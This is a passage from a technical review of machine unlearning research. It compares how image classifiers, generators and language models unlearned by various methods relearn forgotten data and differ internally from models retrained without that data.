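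Membership inference without the fine-tuning step did not detect the problem in Siddiqui and colleagues' SCRUB and Circuit Breakers models. Their simple version of the attack was right 51.6% of the time on SCRUB and 55.0% on Circuit Breakers, compared with 52.2% on the retrained model and 50% by chance. It did expose random labelling, where it was right 94.8% of the time. SCRUB came close to the retrained model on both forget-set accuracy and this privacy test, yet it still held nearly all the information needed to classify the forgotten photographs.

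### Distance and connectivity to the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that separates vulnerable methods from resistant ones. SCRUB, random labelling and Circuit Breakers moved the weights only a short distance from the original model. L1-sparse unlearning and catastrophic forgetting, two of the more resistant methods, moved them further. The paper uses "catastrophic forgetting" to mean continued training on the retain set with strong weight decay. Both methods penalise large weights. Fine-tuning on the retain set without such a penalty failed to unlearn the photographs at all.

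Accuracy stayed high along the straight line in weight space between the original model and the SCRUB model, so the two had linear mode connectivity. Accuracy dropped partway along the lines from the original to the models made by L1-sparse unlearning and catastrophic forgetting. It also dropped between the original and the retrained model, even though both had started training from the same random weights.

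This led Siddiqui and colleagues to propose three methods that separate the unlearned model from the original on purpose:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set.
- Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning, or CBFT, tries to build a barrier. It minimises the loss on the retain set at the current weights and raises the loss, on both the retain and forget sets, at the midpoint between the current and original weights.

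If θ₀ is the original model's weights and θ the current ones, CBFT minimises

L(retain set; θ) − 0.001 · L(retain and forget sets; (θ + θ₀)/2)

and drops the second term whenever the loss at the midpoint exceeds 50.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg never use the forgotten photographs. Weight Distortion adds noise to the original model's weights, while Weight Dist Reg moves the weights away from their original values. Both then train the model on the retain set, so they are closer to partial retraining than to gradient ascent. Weight Distortion resembles the certified method of Koloskova and colleagues, but it adds noise only once and comes with no proof.

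### How well the new methods worked

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than the existing methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning on the retain set alone after different amounts of unlearning. The forget set was made up of atypical photographs.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget-set accuracy before attack | Forget-set accuracy after attack | Test accuracy after attack |
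|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8% | 61.4% | 89.9% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

The number of epochs matters because unlearning has to be faster than retraining to be worth doing. Siddiqui and colleagues took about 3 hours to train a model and about 2.5 hours to run 100 epochs of unlearning, so a method that needs all 100 epochs saves only about half an hour. Weight Distortion gained most of its resistance after one epoch.

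Weight Distortion still doesn't quite meet the standard set by Siddiqui and colleagues, that an unlearned model should gain no more from relearning than the retrained model does. The Weight Distortion models gained between 9 and 18 points from the relearning attack and ended at around 60%, while the retrained model stayed below 50%. Some of the gain may come from general repair of the models, since their test accuracy also rose by about 4 to 6 points. Methods that resisted the attack had lower test accuracy, and the most resistant had the lowest.

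CBFT produced a higher barrier than the other methods but moved the weights less, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less than the other two new methods. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the distance the weights move predicts resistance better than connectivity does. However, CBFT resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100, and Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance on ResNet-34. They attribute the ResNet-34 result to reusing the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18.

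They also tried adding a protective second phase to already unlearned models. Weight Dist Reg and CBFT substantially improved the resistance of SCRUB and Circuit Breakers. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which other researchers designed for language models, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that its predictions stay uncertain after them. It took about 9 hours per model and added no resistance here, despite its reported success with language models.

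Rounding the weights to fewer bits, known as quantization, did not recover the forgotten photographs either, although it can recover forgotten text in language models. Accuracy on the forget set stayed level until the weights had about 8 bits each, when the classifiers collapsed. Some plots show 100% accuracy on the forget set after the collapse, but only because the collapsed model labels every picture an airplane. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that quantization recovers text because unlearning changes each weight of a very large language model so little that rounding cancels the change.

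### Moving away is not the same as approaching the retrained model

Siddiqui and colleagues measured distance from the original model, and a model can move away from the original without getting any closer to a retrained one. Weight Distortion shows this. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each of 11 million weights has a total length of about

0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66

This noise is almost exactly perpendicular to the line from the original model to the retrained one. If those two models were 100 apart, adding the noise would leave the noisy model about √(100² + 66²) ≈ 120 from the retrained one. The fine-tuning that follows changes the weights again, but it isn't designed to move them toward the retrained model's particular weights.

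Distance from the original model cannot cause resistance to relearning, either. Shuffling the neurons in the vulnerable SCRUB model's hidden layers would leave its outputs unchanged but move its weights far from the original's, probably with a barrier between them. Fine-tuning on the retain set would still restore its accuracy on the forgotten photographs just as easily.

The distance a method moved the weights predicted its resistance to relearning in these experiments because the methods that moved them furthest added noise, shrank the weights or pushed them out of place, and then rebuilt the model without the forget set. That process probably destroys the small adjustments that stored individual photographs. These methods' accuracy after relearning also came much closer to the retrained model's, which is better evidence for them than distance.

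### Forgetting a whole class

When the forget set is a whole class, a retrained model has never seen an example of that class but may still learn it quickly. A network trained on cats, dogs and horses has features that also help it recognise deer. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence that an unlearned model retained knowledge of the class.

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples of the forgotten class, which works on language models, did not restore the class in image classifiers. A more specialised attack relies on the fact that examples of the class still cluster together inside the network. It estimates the cluster's centre from a few examples, then uses that centre to rebuild the part of the final layer that recognises the class.

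Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, object that an attack with real examples may build a new category instead of finding an old one. Their audit uses no photographs at all:

1. Generate random vectors of the kind that the classifier's final layer takes as input.
2. Let the final layer assign each vector to one of the retained classes.
3. Keep the most confident assignments as they are, and relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten class.
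4. Train only the final layer on these vectors, then test the model on real photographs.

The uncertain vectors lie near the boundaries between classes, where the forgotten class may once have had its own region. If training on these vectors makes the model recognise real photographs of that class, its earlier layers must still be able to separate those photographs from others.

A retrained model's layers might also allow recovery of the forgotten class, so Dehghani and colleagues calculate a score that combines this recovery with accuracy on the other classes, then subtract the score of a classifier retrained without the forgotten class. They tested three network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some of them exceeded the retrained classifier. Without the control, the others would have looked like failures of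 unlearning, even though a model that had never seen the class scored at least as high.

### Relearning in image generators

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, applied a similar control to variational autoencoders, networks that learn to turn random numbers into images. They removed the digit 1 from a model trained on MNIST and male faces from one trained on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Their own methods, UNO and UNO-S, train on the retain set while pushing the gradients for the retain and forget sets towards right angles to each other, so that improving on one set has little effect on the other.

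They then trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and did the same to a model trained only on the retain set. If p₀ and p₅₀ are the shares of generated images that show the forgotten class before and after these steps, the relearning score is

|p₅₀ − p₀| for the unlearned model / |p₅₀ − p₀| for the retrained model

A score of 1 means both changed by the same amount. The other methods in the table are gradient surgery, which removes the part of the retain-set gradient that conflicts with forgetting, and a feature-unlearning method by Moon and colleagues.

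| Method | Digit 1 (MNIST) | Male faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Moon and colleagues' method | 0.26 | 1.44 |

On faces, every unlearned model relearned more than the retrained one, which Mandal and Gottwald take as a sign that the weights still encoded male faces. They count the low scores on digits as successful unlearning. But a score of 0.27 is far from a match. The retrained model learned the digit much more readily, so something in the unlearned models impeded relearning. Plain gradient ascent scored 0 on the digits, and its output was by then unrecognisable, so damage alone can produce a low score. The other models still generated good digits, which makes damage a less obvious explanation for their low scores.

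Each score comes from a single attack and 128 generated images. The published ratios are consistent with an increase of 70 male faces for the retrained model and 93 to 107 for the unlearned ones. Differences this large are unlikely to come from image sampling, but repeating the attack with a different set of 20 photographs could change them. Mandal and Gottwald did not run the control on their largest model, an image generator trained on ImageNet, because retraining it would have taken too much compute.

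### Relearning convergence delay

Accuracy after a fixed number of steps depends on when the experimenter stops. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose adding up the error over the whole course of relearning. They train the unlearned model on the forget set and record the error Eₜ after each epoch t. If E* is the error that remains once the model has fully relearned the data, the delay over K epochs is

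RCD = Σₜ (Eₜ − E*), for t from 0 to K

Suppose two models start with an error of 40% and eventually approach zero. If the first halves its error every epoch, its delay approaches 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + … = 0.8. If the second cuts its error by only 5% of its current value each epoch, its delay approaches 0.4/0.05 = 8. Their delays differ by a factor of ten, although they had the same accuracy before relearning.

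In one comparison of image classifiers, the retrained model had a relearning delay of 44.91, compared with 30.82 for random labelling, 8.37 for SCRUB and 4.32 for plain fine-tuning on the retain set. The attack trains on the entire forget set, so every model would learn it eventually, and a delay is hard to interpret without the retrained model's for comparison. SCRUB relearned the data far faster than the retrained model, which had never seen it before.

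Tran and Woo recommend making the relearning delay as long as possible. If the aim is to imitate retraining, matching the retrained model's delay is a better target, since damage to the model can also lengthen the delay. When they deleted a random 30% of TinyImageNet, saliency unlearning had a relatively long delay, but its accuracy on the retain set was only 57%, compared with 93% for the retrained model.

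Their own method trains on the retain set, mixes a little random noise into the weights at every step, and can also use gradient ascent on the forget set. It resembles Weight Distortion but spreads the noise out over time. It produced long delays in classifiers while keeping accuracy close to the retrained model's. For convex losses and ordinary gradient descent, the theory bounds the delay by the condition number times the initial excess loss.

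The advantage disappeared when Tran and Woo removed nudity from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and relearned it with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Adding noise and gradient ascent to an existing method shortened the delay from 538 to 517. Tran and Woo acknowledge that their framework is less effective against Adam. One likely reason is that separate step sizes partly compensate for a large condition number. The experiment had no retrained Stable Diffusion for comparison, so these figures don't show how long the delay should have been.

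### Speech models that lost a language

Models can also forget without any unlearning method. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied in *Lost but not erased* why people adopted from abroad as children relearn the sounds of their birth language unusually fast, even when they remember none of it. They trained speech-recognition models with 109 million weights on one language, then switched abruptly to another, using about 1,000 hours of speech for each of English, French and German.

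A speech-to-text model trained on German and then on French soon forgot its German. After 4,000 training updates in French, it predicted 25.9% of German word pieces correctly, compared with 25.4% when its text decoder received scrambled input instead of the real audio. By the end of training, its accuracy in French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

Plantinga and colleagues then taught German to both models. The model that had lost German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%). The French-only model serves as the retrained control, since its training data never included German. They also used a control that had switched from English to French, to check whether learning any earlier language would help as much. The model that had lost German needed 12.8% fewer steps than this second control,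 so most of the advantage came from German itself.

They also swapped groups of layers between the model that had lost German and the French-only model. Swapping the earliest layers, which process sound before the network identifies speech sounds, reduced the advantage more than swapping any later group.

The saving is modest compared with the full recovery that Siddiqui and colleagues found, and the model still needed German speech to relearn German. Still, long training on French removed nearly all of the model's measurable German ability but left a trace that sped up relearning. The learning rate stayed high throughout the French training, so the trace did not survive merely because the updates had become too small to erase it.

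### From small models to language models

In the airplane relearning experiments, the unlearned model reaches nearly 100% accuracy, while the retrained one stays below 50%. Because these are small models with known training data, disputes about the wording of questions or the limits of a topic can't explain the difference, as they might in experiments on dangerous knowledge. One such result is enough to show that an unlearning method can come close to a retrained model's accuracy before relearning and still leave the information in the weights.

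It is harder to infer how often this happens in language models, and by how much. A classifier has to memorise an atypical photograph as an isolated fact, but knowledge of biology is spread over many documents that support one another. Siddiqui and colleagues' attacker also fine-tunes on the whole retain set ten times. For a language model, the equivalent would be most of its pretraining text, which few attackers could obtain or afford to train on. TAR and quantization both gave different results on image classifiers from those reported for language models, so rankings of attacks and defences may not hold for language models either.

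TOFU allows a closer test because it has a comparison model fine-tuned without the forgotten authors. *Distance Is Not Enough* includes this control in its attacks on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The table shows extraction strength, which measures how readily a model reproduces the forgotten answers, averaged over three sizes of forget set. Selective pruning and forget–retain pruning, the paper's own method, both set chosen weights to zero.

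| Model | Before attack | After retain-set fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on both sets | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | not reported |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.75 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.77 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 | 120.6 |
| Forget–retain pruning | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 81.4 |

Siddiqui and colleagues' main finding holds here. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone revived forgotten answers in every unlearned model, most of all with RMU, and left the retrained model unchanged. But the size of the effect varies between models. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the same fine-tuning raised RMU's score only from 0.054 to 0.123.

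Their finding that greater distance goes with less relearning holds only roughly. The two pruned models moved much further than the others and relearned less, though they lost some general usefulness. But NPO and RMU moved almost equally far and relearned very different amounts, and forget–retain pruning resisted relearning better than selective pruning despite moving less.

Even this comparison covers only knowledge learned during fine-tuning. For knowledge learned during pretraining, the matching control is a language model pretrained without the relevant documents, and training one takes far more computation than any experiment in this section.

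## Models that match retraining in outputs but differ inside

In the relearning experiments on small models, the unlearned models matched the retrained one only roughly, on accuracy and sometimes on a membership inference score, so they may have relearned faster because of output differences that nobody measured. A stricter test would first make the two models' outputs nearly identical and then compare how they relearn.

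### Training the original model to copy a retrained one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran this test on small language models in two settings:

- **Language.** The original model has about 100 million weights and learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The retrained model has the same design and learned from the English alone.
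- **Arithmetic.** The original model has about 300 million weights and learned all four arithmetic operations, mixed with English web text. The retrained model saw addition and subtraction, with more English text in place of multiplication and division.

They then used distillation, in which a student model learns to give every possible next token the same probability as a teacher does. If the teacher gives token k the probability pₖ and the student gives it qₖ, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

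KL = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The retrained model was the teacher. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both read the full mix of text, including the Korean or the multiplication and division, and learned to predict what the retrained model would predict there. The loss approached zero for both students, so both came very close to retrain equivalence.

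Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the students and the teacher on the forget set for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens of Korean in the language setting). They tried ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and recorded the most successful attack at each point. At every learning rate, the student that started from the original weights relearned much faster than the retrained model. The student that started from random weights relearned at almost the same speed as the retrained model.

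This method is impractical because it needs a retrained model, but it is the best case for methods that train a model only on its outputs. Even so, the weights kept enough information about Korean to speed up relearning. The distillation loss compares only outputs, so once they match, nothing pushes the model to remove that information from its earlier layers. Exposure to Korean text during distillation can't explain the difference, since both students were trained on the same text.

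The outputs matched on average over text like the training data, but the models might still have differed on unusual inputs. The forget set was also half of the original language model's training data. A whole language probably leaves more reusable structure in a network than one person's records would, so the gap could be smaller for an ordinary deletion request.

### Distilling into a damaged copy

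The result for the student with random weights suggests a practical method of unlearning first and then distilling the unlearned model into a new network. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes the model towards uniform predictions on the forget set. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and some came close to the retrained model.

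The result depends on which unlearning method produced the teacher. In the arithmetic setting, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1% and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 80%. RMU left accuracy at 6.8% on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction, and its student resisted relearning less well than MaxEnt's.

Training a new network from random weights takes about as much computation as retraining. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, starts from a partly damaged network instead:

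1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to get a model with weights θ.
2. Make a copy and damage it, using random numbers N of the kind that normally initialise a network: θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN.
3. Distil the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy recovers at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The setting α controls how much of the old weights survives, and β scales the noise. With α = 1 and β = 1, the copy starts from random weights. In most of the experiments β was 0.1, so the formula mainly shrinks the weights. For example, with α = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 and a random number of 0.2 give

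0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212

A higher α made the model harder to relearn but made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the retrained model did while using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas retraining on filtered data requires deciding whether to keep each document.

The compute figure counts training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher. With batches of equal size, this adds roughly a third to the computation per step, so most of the apparent saving could disappear. The saving in labels is unaffected and matters more for dangerous knowledge, which is hard to find in a large collection of text.

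UNDO worked less well on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, and tested the result with seven attacks. UNDO made MaxEnt and RMU more resistant, but accuracy on the MMLU test of general knowledge was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods, including SAM, offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

They attribute this to too little distillation. They were limited to 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Gemma had originally trained on, and that was not enough to repair heavy damage. The original model scored 55% on MMLU. After damage and repair, it scored 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35 and 25% (chance) with α = 0.6. They therefore used 0.25 for the WMDP test, although they had used 0.6 to compare methods on the small models. A developer with the full pretraining data could distil for longer, but nobody has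 yet shown that the stronger setting works on a model of this size.

### How one update separates equal outputs

A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the final layer, the head, multiplies these by weights to produce the prediction. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) points out that the head may ignore some of the features. If its weights are 1 and 0, an image with features (3, 0) and one with features (3, 7) both produce an output of 3. An unlearned model could therefore keep information about the forget set in the second feature while its outputs match the retrained model's exactly.

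As in the earlier example of a network with two weights, such a match may not survive further training. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, consider two models with identical outputs on N examples and update only their heads, by one step of gradient descent on a single example. For one input, suppose the retrained model has feature 1 and head weight 1, while the unlearned model has feature 2 and head weight 0.5. Both output 1. The update subtracts the learning rate times the feature times the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. If that gradient is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new outputs are

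retrained: (1 + 0.1 × 1) × 1 = 1.1

unlearned: (0.5 + 0.1 × 2) × 2 = 1.4

The larger feature affects the output twice, first by making the change in the weight larger and then by multiplying the new weight.

Their theorem gives the size of the separation for any number of features and examples. Let Rᵢ and Uᵢ be the retrained and unlearned models' predictions on all N examples after one update on example i, let gᵢ be the gradient for that example, and let η be the learning rate. Let K be a table with one entry for each pair of examples, found by multiplying their features together one by one and adding up the results. Then

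Σᵢ ‖Rᵢ − Uᵢ‖² / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖K_retrained − K_unlearned‖²

In the case above, the left side is 0.3² / (0.1² × 1²) = 9 and the right side is (1 − 4)² = 9. The two models still agree after every possible single update only if their tables are the same.

Reordering the neurons in the last hidden layer changes the weights but not K, so differences in K are easier to interpret than distances between weights. But the theorem covers only one training step on the head, with the earlier layers fixed. It also applies to any two models with equal outputs, including two retrained ones. If an unlearned model and a retrained one separate after an update, that is therefore evidence of failed unlearning only if they separate more than retrained models do from each other.

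### Features that only retraining learns

Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which retraining adds a feature that the original model never had, so taking something away from the original model would not be enough to match the retrained one internally.

Each example in the dataset has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and a shortcut, which is a number that always has the same sign as y. It also has two other numbers whose product has the same sign as y in the retain set and the opposite sign in the forget set. The label can't be determined from either of these two numbers alone, so predicting it from both is a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem.

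They scale the numbers so that the two relations cancel. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the product is 0.01y in the retain set and −0.99y in the forget set, and its average relation to the label is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Training therefore gives the original model no net push toward using the product, and the model learns only the shortcut. Once the forget set is removed, the product becomes useful. The network's weights for the product grow in proportion to their own size, so their growth compounds, and the product eventually dominates the shortcut even though the shortcut still predicts every label correctly. This can happen however small the forget set is.

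For the small network in this construction, random labelling provably does not reproduce the change. The strength of the shortcut relative to the product converges to (1 − ε)/(2ε), where ε is the forget set's share of the data. With ε = 0.01 this is 49.5, whereas under retraining it tends to zero. Adding ordinary training on the retain set does not change this limit. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained model's balance of features, but it can take nearly as long as retraining because the original model is so confident on the forget set that its gradients are tiny at first.

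The exact cancellation is artificial, so the proof shows that a deletion can have this effect but not how often it does. The proof still rules out a general claim that unlearning only has to erase things, because subtracting features from the original model could never produce the retrained one in this example.

### Missing features in a vision transformer

Dolgova and colleagues looked for the same effect in real networks, using ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-100. The dataset's 100 classes are sorted into 20 broader groups, and they deleted one class from each group, or 20% of the training data. They trained 20 original and 20 retrained models with different random seeds and made 20 unlearned models with each of eight methods.

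To find features that recur across models, they show every model the same images and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which each model's features vary most. Each of a model's 75 strongest directions gives a response pattern, with one number per image. They group similar patterns from different models and treat each group as one feature, with an average strength w.

For each feature t of the retrained models, they search all the unlearned models for the pattern most correlated with it. If that correlation is ρₜ and γ is the level that counts as a full match, the penalty for the feature is

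dₜ = √(1 − min(1, ρₜ/γ)²)

and the total discrepancy is

D = √(Σₜ wₜ²dₜ²) / √(Σₜ wₜ²)

Suppose the retrained models have two features, with strengths 4 and 3. If the first has a full match, its penalty is 0. If the best match for the second reaches 60% of γ, its penalty is 0.8, and D = (3 × 0.8)/5 = 0.48. Swapping the two sets of models measures features that the unlearned models have and the retrained ones lack.

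Some of the original models' features disappeared after retraining, and new ones emerged to a similar extent. The unlearned models varied a great deal. Some kept features close to those of the original models, while others moved far from them without getting close to the retrained models' features.

They then tested whether missing features matter for a new task by freezing each model's earlier layers and training a new head to classify Flowers-102, a collection of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The table gives each model's accuracy after unlearning, its discrepancy on the flower photographs and the accuracy of its new head.

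| Method | Forget-set accuracy | Test accuracy | Missing features | Flowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 86.7% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 70.6% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| Saliency unlearning | 0.9% | 66.3% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.3% | 65.0% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
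| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 65.4% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labelling | 0.4% | 65.1% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ without the deleted data, and representation unlearning tries to remove information about the forget set from the features. LTD comes from earlier work by Dolgova and Stich, NegGrad+ is a version of gradient difference, and AMUN trains on adversarial examples. The test accuracies include the deleted classes, which a retrained model always gets wrong.

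Methods with more missing features tended to perform worse on flowers, with a rank correlation of −0.93 between the two columns across the eight methods. But ordinary test accuracy predicts the flower results almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.86, so the outputs alone could have predicted much of the difference.

The flower results also look more like damage than a failure to learn anything new. The original model scored 89.71% with a discrepancy of 0.049, so it already had most of the features that the weaker unlearned models lacked. The models' ability to tell flowers apart probably came from the transformer they all started from, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large image collection. Retraining repeated only the later training on CIFAR-100 and kept that ability, while several unlearning methods damaged it. Influence unlearning has almost the best score because it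 changed the model very little, and the model still correctly classified every training photograph it was supposed to forget.

The relearning test addresses deletion more directly. Dolgova and colleagues trained a new head for each frozen model on the retain set and half of the forget set, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. The more an unlearned model's features for forget-set photographs differed from those of the retrained models, the more its accuracy differed from theirs. The original models and those produced by influence unlearning did not fit this trend and formed a separate cluster.

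Representation unlearning came closest to retraining on the three standard accuracy measures. But it had the largest feature discrepancy of any method on the forget set, and one of the largest accuracy gaps after relearning. The discrepancy predicts the size of the difference in relearning but not its direction, since some unlearned models relearned more than the retrained model and others less.

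The results were broadly the same for ResNet-56, an older kind of image network. This was also true when the deleted data made up only 4.64% of the total and consisted of blue-bordered photographs of sea animals and green-bordered photographs of plants. In a test on photographs of house numbers, most methods produced models whose features stayed close to the original model's.

### Restoring the missing features

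A correlation between missing features and later behaviour could have another cause, such as general damage. Dolgova and colleagues therefore edited the features directly. They paired each unlearned model with a retrained model from the same seed, deleted response patterns that only the unlearned model had, and added patterns that only the retrained model had. They made these edits in four stages, each correcting more of the discrepancy, and trained a new head after each stage.

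For saliency unlearning, adding the missing patterns recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on photographs of cat and dog breeds, but adding random patterns did not. In the relearning test, correcting the features brought accuracy much closer to the retrained model's. Deleting the same patterns and adding random ones also helped, though less, but with AMUN it increased the gap with the retrained model.

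The random patterns are a weak control for the flower and pet tasks. They add no new information, because each is a weighted sum of features the unlearned model already has, and a new head can form such sums. The targeted patterns add responses computed by the retrained model, and any useful part of that model's features might have produced some improvement. A better control would add patterns from the retrained model that the unlearned model already matched. The interventions show that the missing patterns carry information useful for later tasks, but they don't establish that the discrepancy measure picks out the patterns that matter most. Because they require a retrained model, they are a diagnostic tool and not an unlearning method.

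### Comparing features when a class is deleted

Yong and colleagues compare features with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It starts from the same kind of table as the theorem about head updates, with one entry for each pair of images, and measures how similar two models' tables are:

CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. A score of 1 means the tables are the same apart from overall scale. Reordering the neurons or multiplying every feature by the same number doesn't change the score, so CKA would not detect the difference between feature 1 and feature 2 in the worked case above.

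The researchers made a ResNet-18 forget one class of CIFAR-10, then retrained ten models without that class as a reference group and one more as a control. The CKA column in the table gives each model's average similarity to the reference group on the forgotten class. For the last column, they froze each model and trained a new head on all ten classes to see how easily the features still separated the forgotten one.

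| Model | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | CKA with retrained models | Forget-set accuracy with new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained control | 0.00% | 98.74% | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 98.98% | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0.00% | 97.39% | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 97.87% | 0.087 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0.00% | 98.36% | 0.627 | 83.4% |
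| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.90% | 0.630 | 70.2% |

All five unlearned models look successful on the two accuracy measures, but none has features as similar to the retrained models' as the control does. SCRUB's and Amnesiac's features are less similar to the retrained models' than the original model's are. The last two methods, from *POUR* (2025), are designed to change a model's features as well as its outputs. They came closest to the retrained models on CKA, but a new head could still recover the forgotten class from POUR-P's features 83% of the time.

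The two internal measures also disagree, so no single measure is enough to show whether a model's features match a retrained model's. With a new head, SCRUB is almost indistinguishable from the retrained model, but by CKA it is less similar to the retrained model than the original model was before unlearning.

Yong and colleagues also measured how far, and in which direction, each model's average features had moved from the original's. On the forgotten class, SCRUB's features moved in nearly the same direction as the retrained model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.925 (0.956 for the control). On the retain set, the similarity was −0.280, compared with 0.543 for the control. Most of the other methods were also much closer to retraining on the forgotten class than on the retain set.

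A relearning test measured how many epochs of fine-tuning on five photographs from the forgotten class each model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new photographs of that class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs in all three of its runs, and POUR-D took 15 or 16 in two of three. Both also remained more accurate on the other classes than the retrained models. SCRUB needed only 4 or 5 epochs, but by then it misclassified every photograph from the other classes, so its speed is weak evidence that it had retained knowledge of the forgotten class.

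Amnesiac never reached 90% in three relearning runs, although its features were very unlike the retrained models' and a new head recovered the class fairly well. Features that differ from a retrained model's can therefore slow relearning as well as speed it up.

### Larger collections of images

The mismatch also appears on a harder task. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 random classes from ImageNet-1K. The unlearned ResNet-50 models came close to the retrained model in accuracy, but every one was still more similar to the original model than to the retrained one by CKA. The methods also ranked differently by CKA than by accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that the methods tended either to damage the features badly or to change little except the final classifier.

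They also argue that deleting random classes is too easy a test of features. A network that no longer has to recognize one breed of dog still needs most of the same features for the others, so even a retrained model's features may barely change. Their harder test deletes classes that resemble those in a later task. They then classify that task's images by finding the nearest examples in feature space, and compare the accuracy with a retrained model's. *Erase at the Core* (2026) makes the same comparison on three other image collections, and also measures how much more the features reveal about the forgotten labels than a retrained model's do.

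*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) interprets similar measurements differently. It compared original, retrained and unlearned transformers layer by layer and found that early layers stayed very similar in all three, with most of the differences in later layers. It concludes that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the internal changes that retraining makes.

Lee and colleagues' student with random weights partly supports this view. It relearned at the same speed as its teacher, although nothing in its training required the two to have the same features. Having the same features may be sufficient for similar behaviour later, but it is probably not necessary. How much a mismatch matters also depends on how people will use the model. Yong and colleagues accept that comparing outputs may be enough when outsiders can only query a model. It isn't enough when outsiders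 can download the weights or when the developer plans to train the model further.

### Retrained models also differ from one another

The main objection to these comparisons is the same one that undermines distances between weights: models retrained with different seeds have different features too.

Retrained models with different seeds have a CKA below 1 with each other, so *AI Engram* (2026) treats that value as the realistic upper limit for an unlearned model. Yong and colleagues use their ten retrained models to estimate a normal range, which is about 0.78 to 0.84 for the forgotten class. The retrained control fell within the normal range on five of their six measures and gave an unclear result on the sixth. The unlearned models fell outside it on all six, except for POUR-P, which gave unclear results on two. The range may be unusually narrow because every ResNet-18 in this experiment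 started from the same pretrained weights. Models trained from different random weights would probably have varied more.

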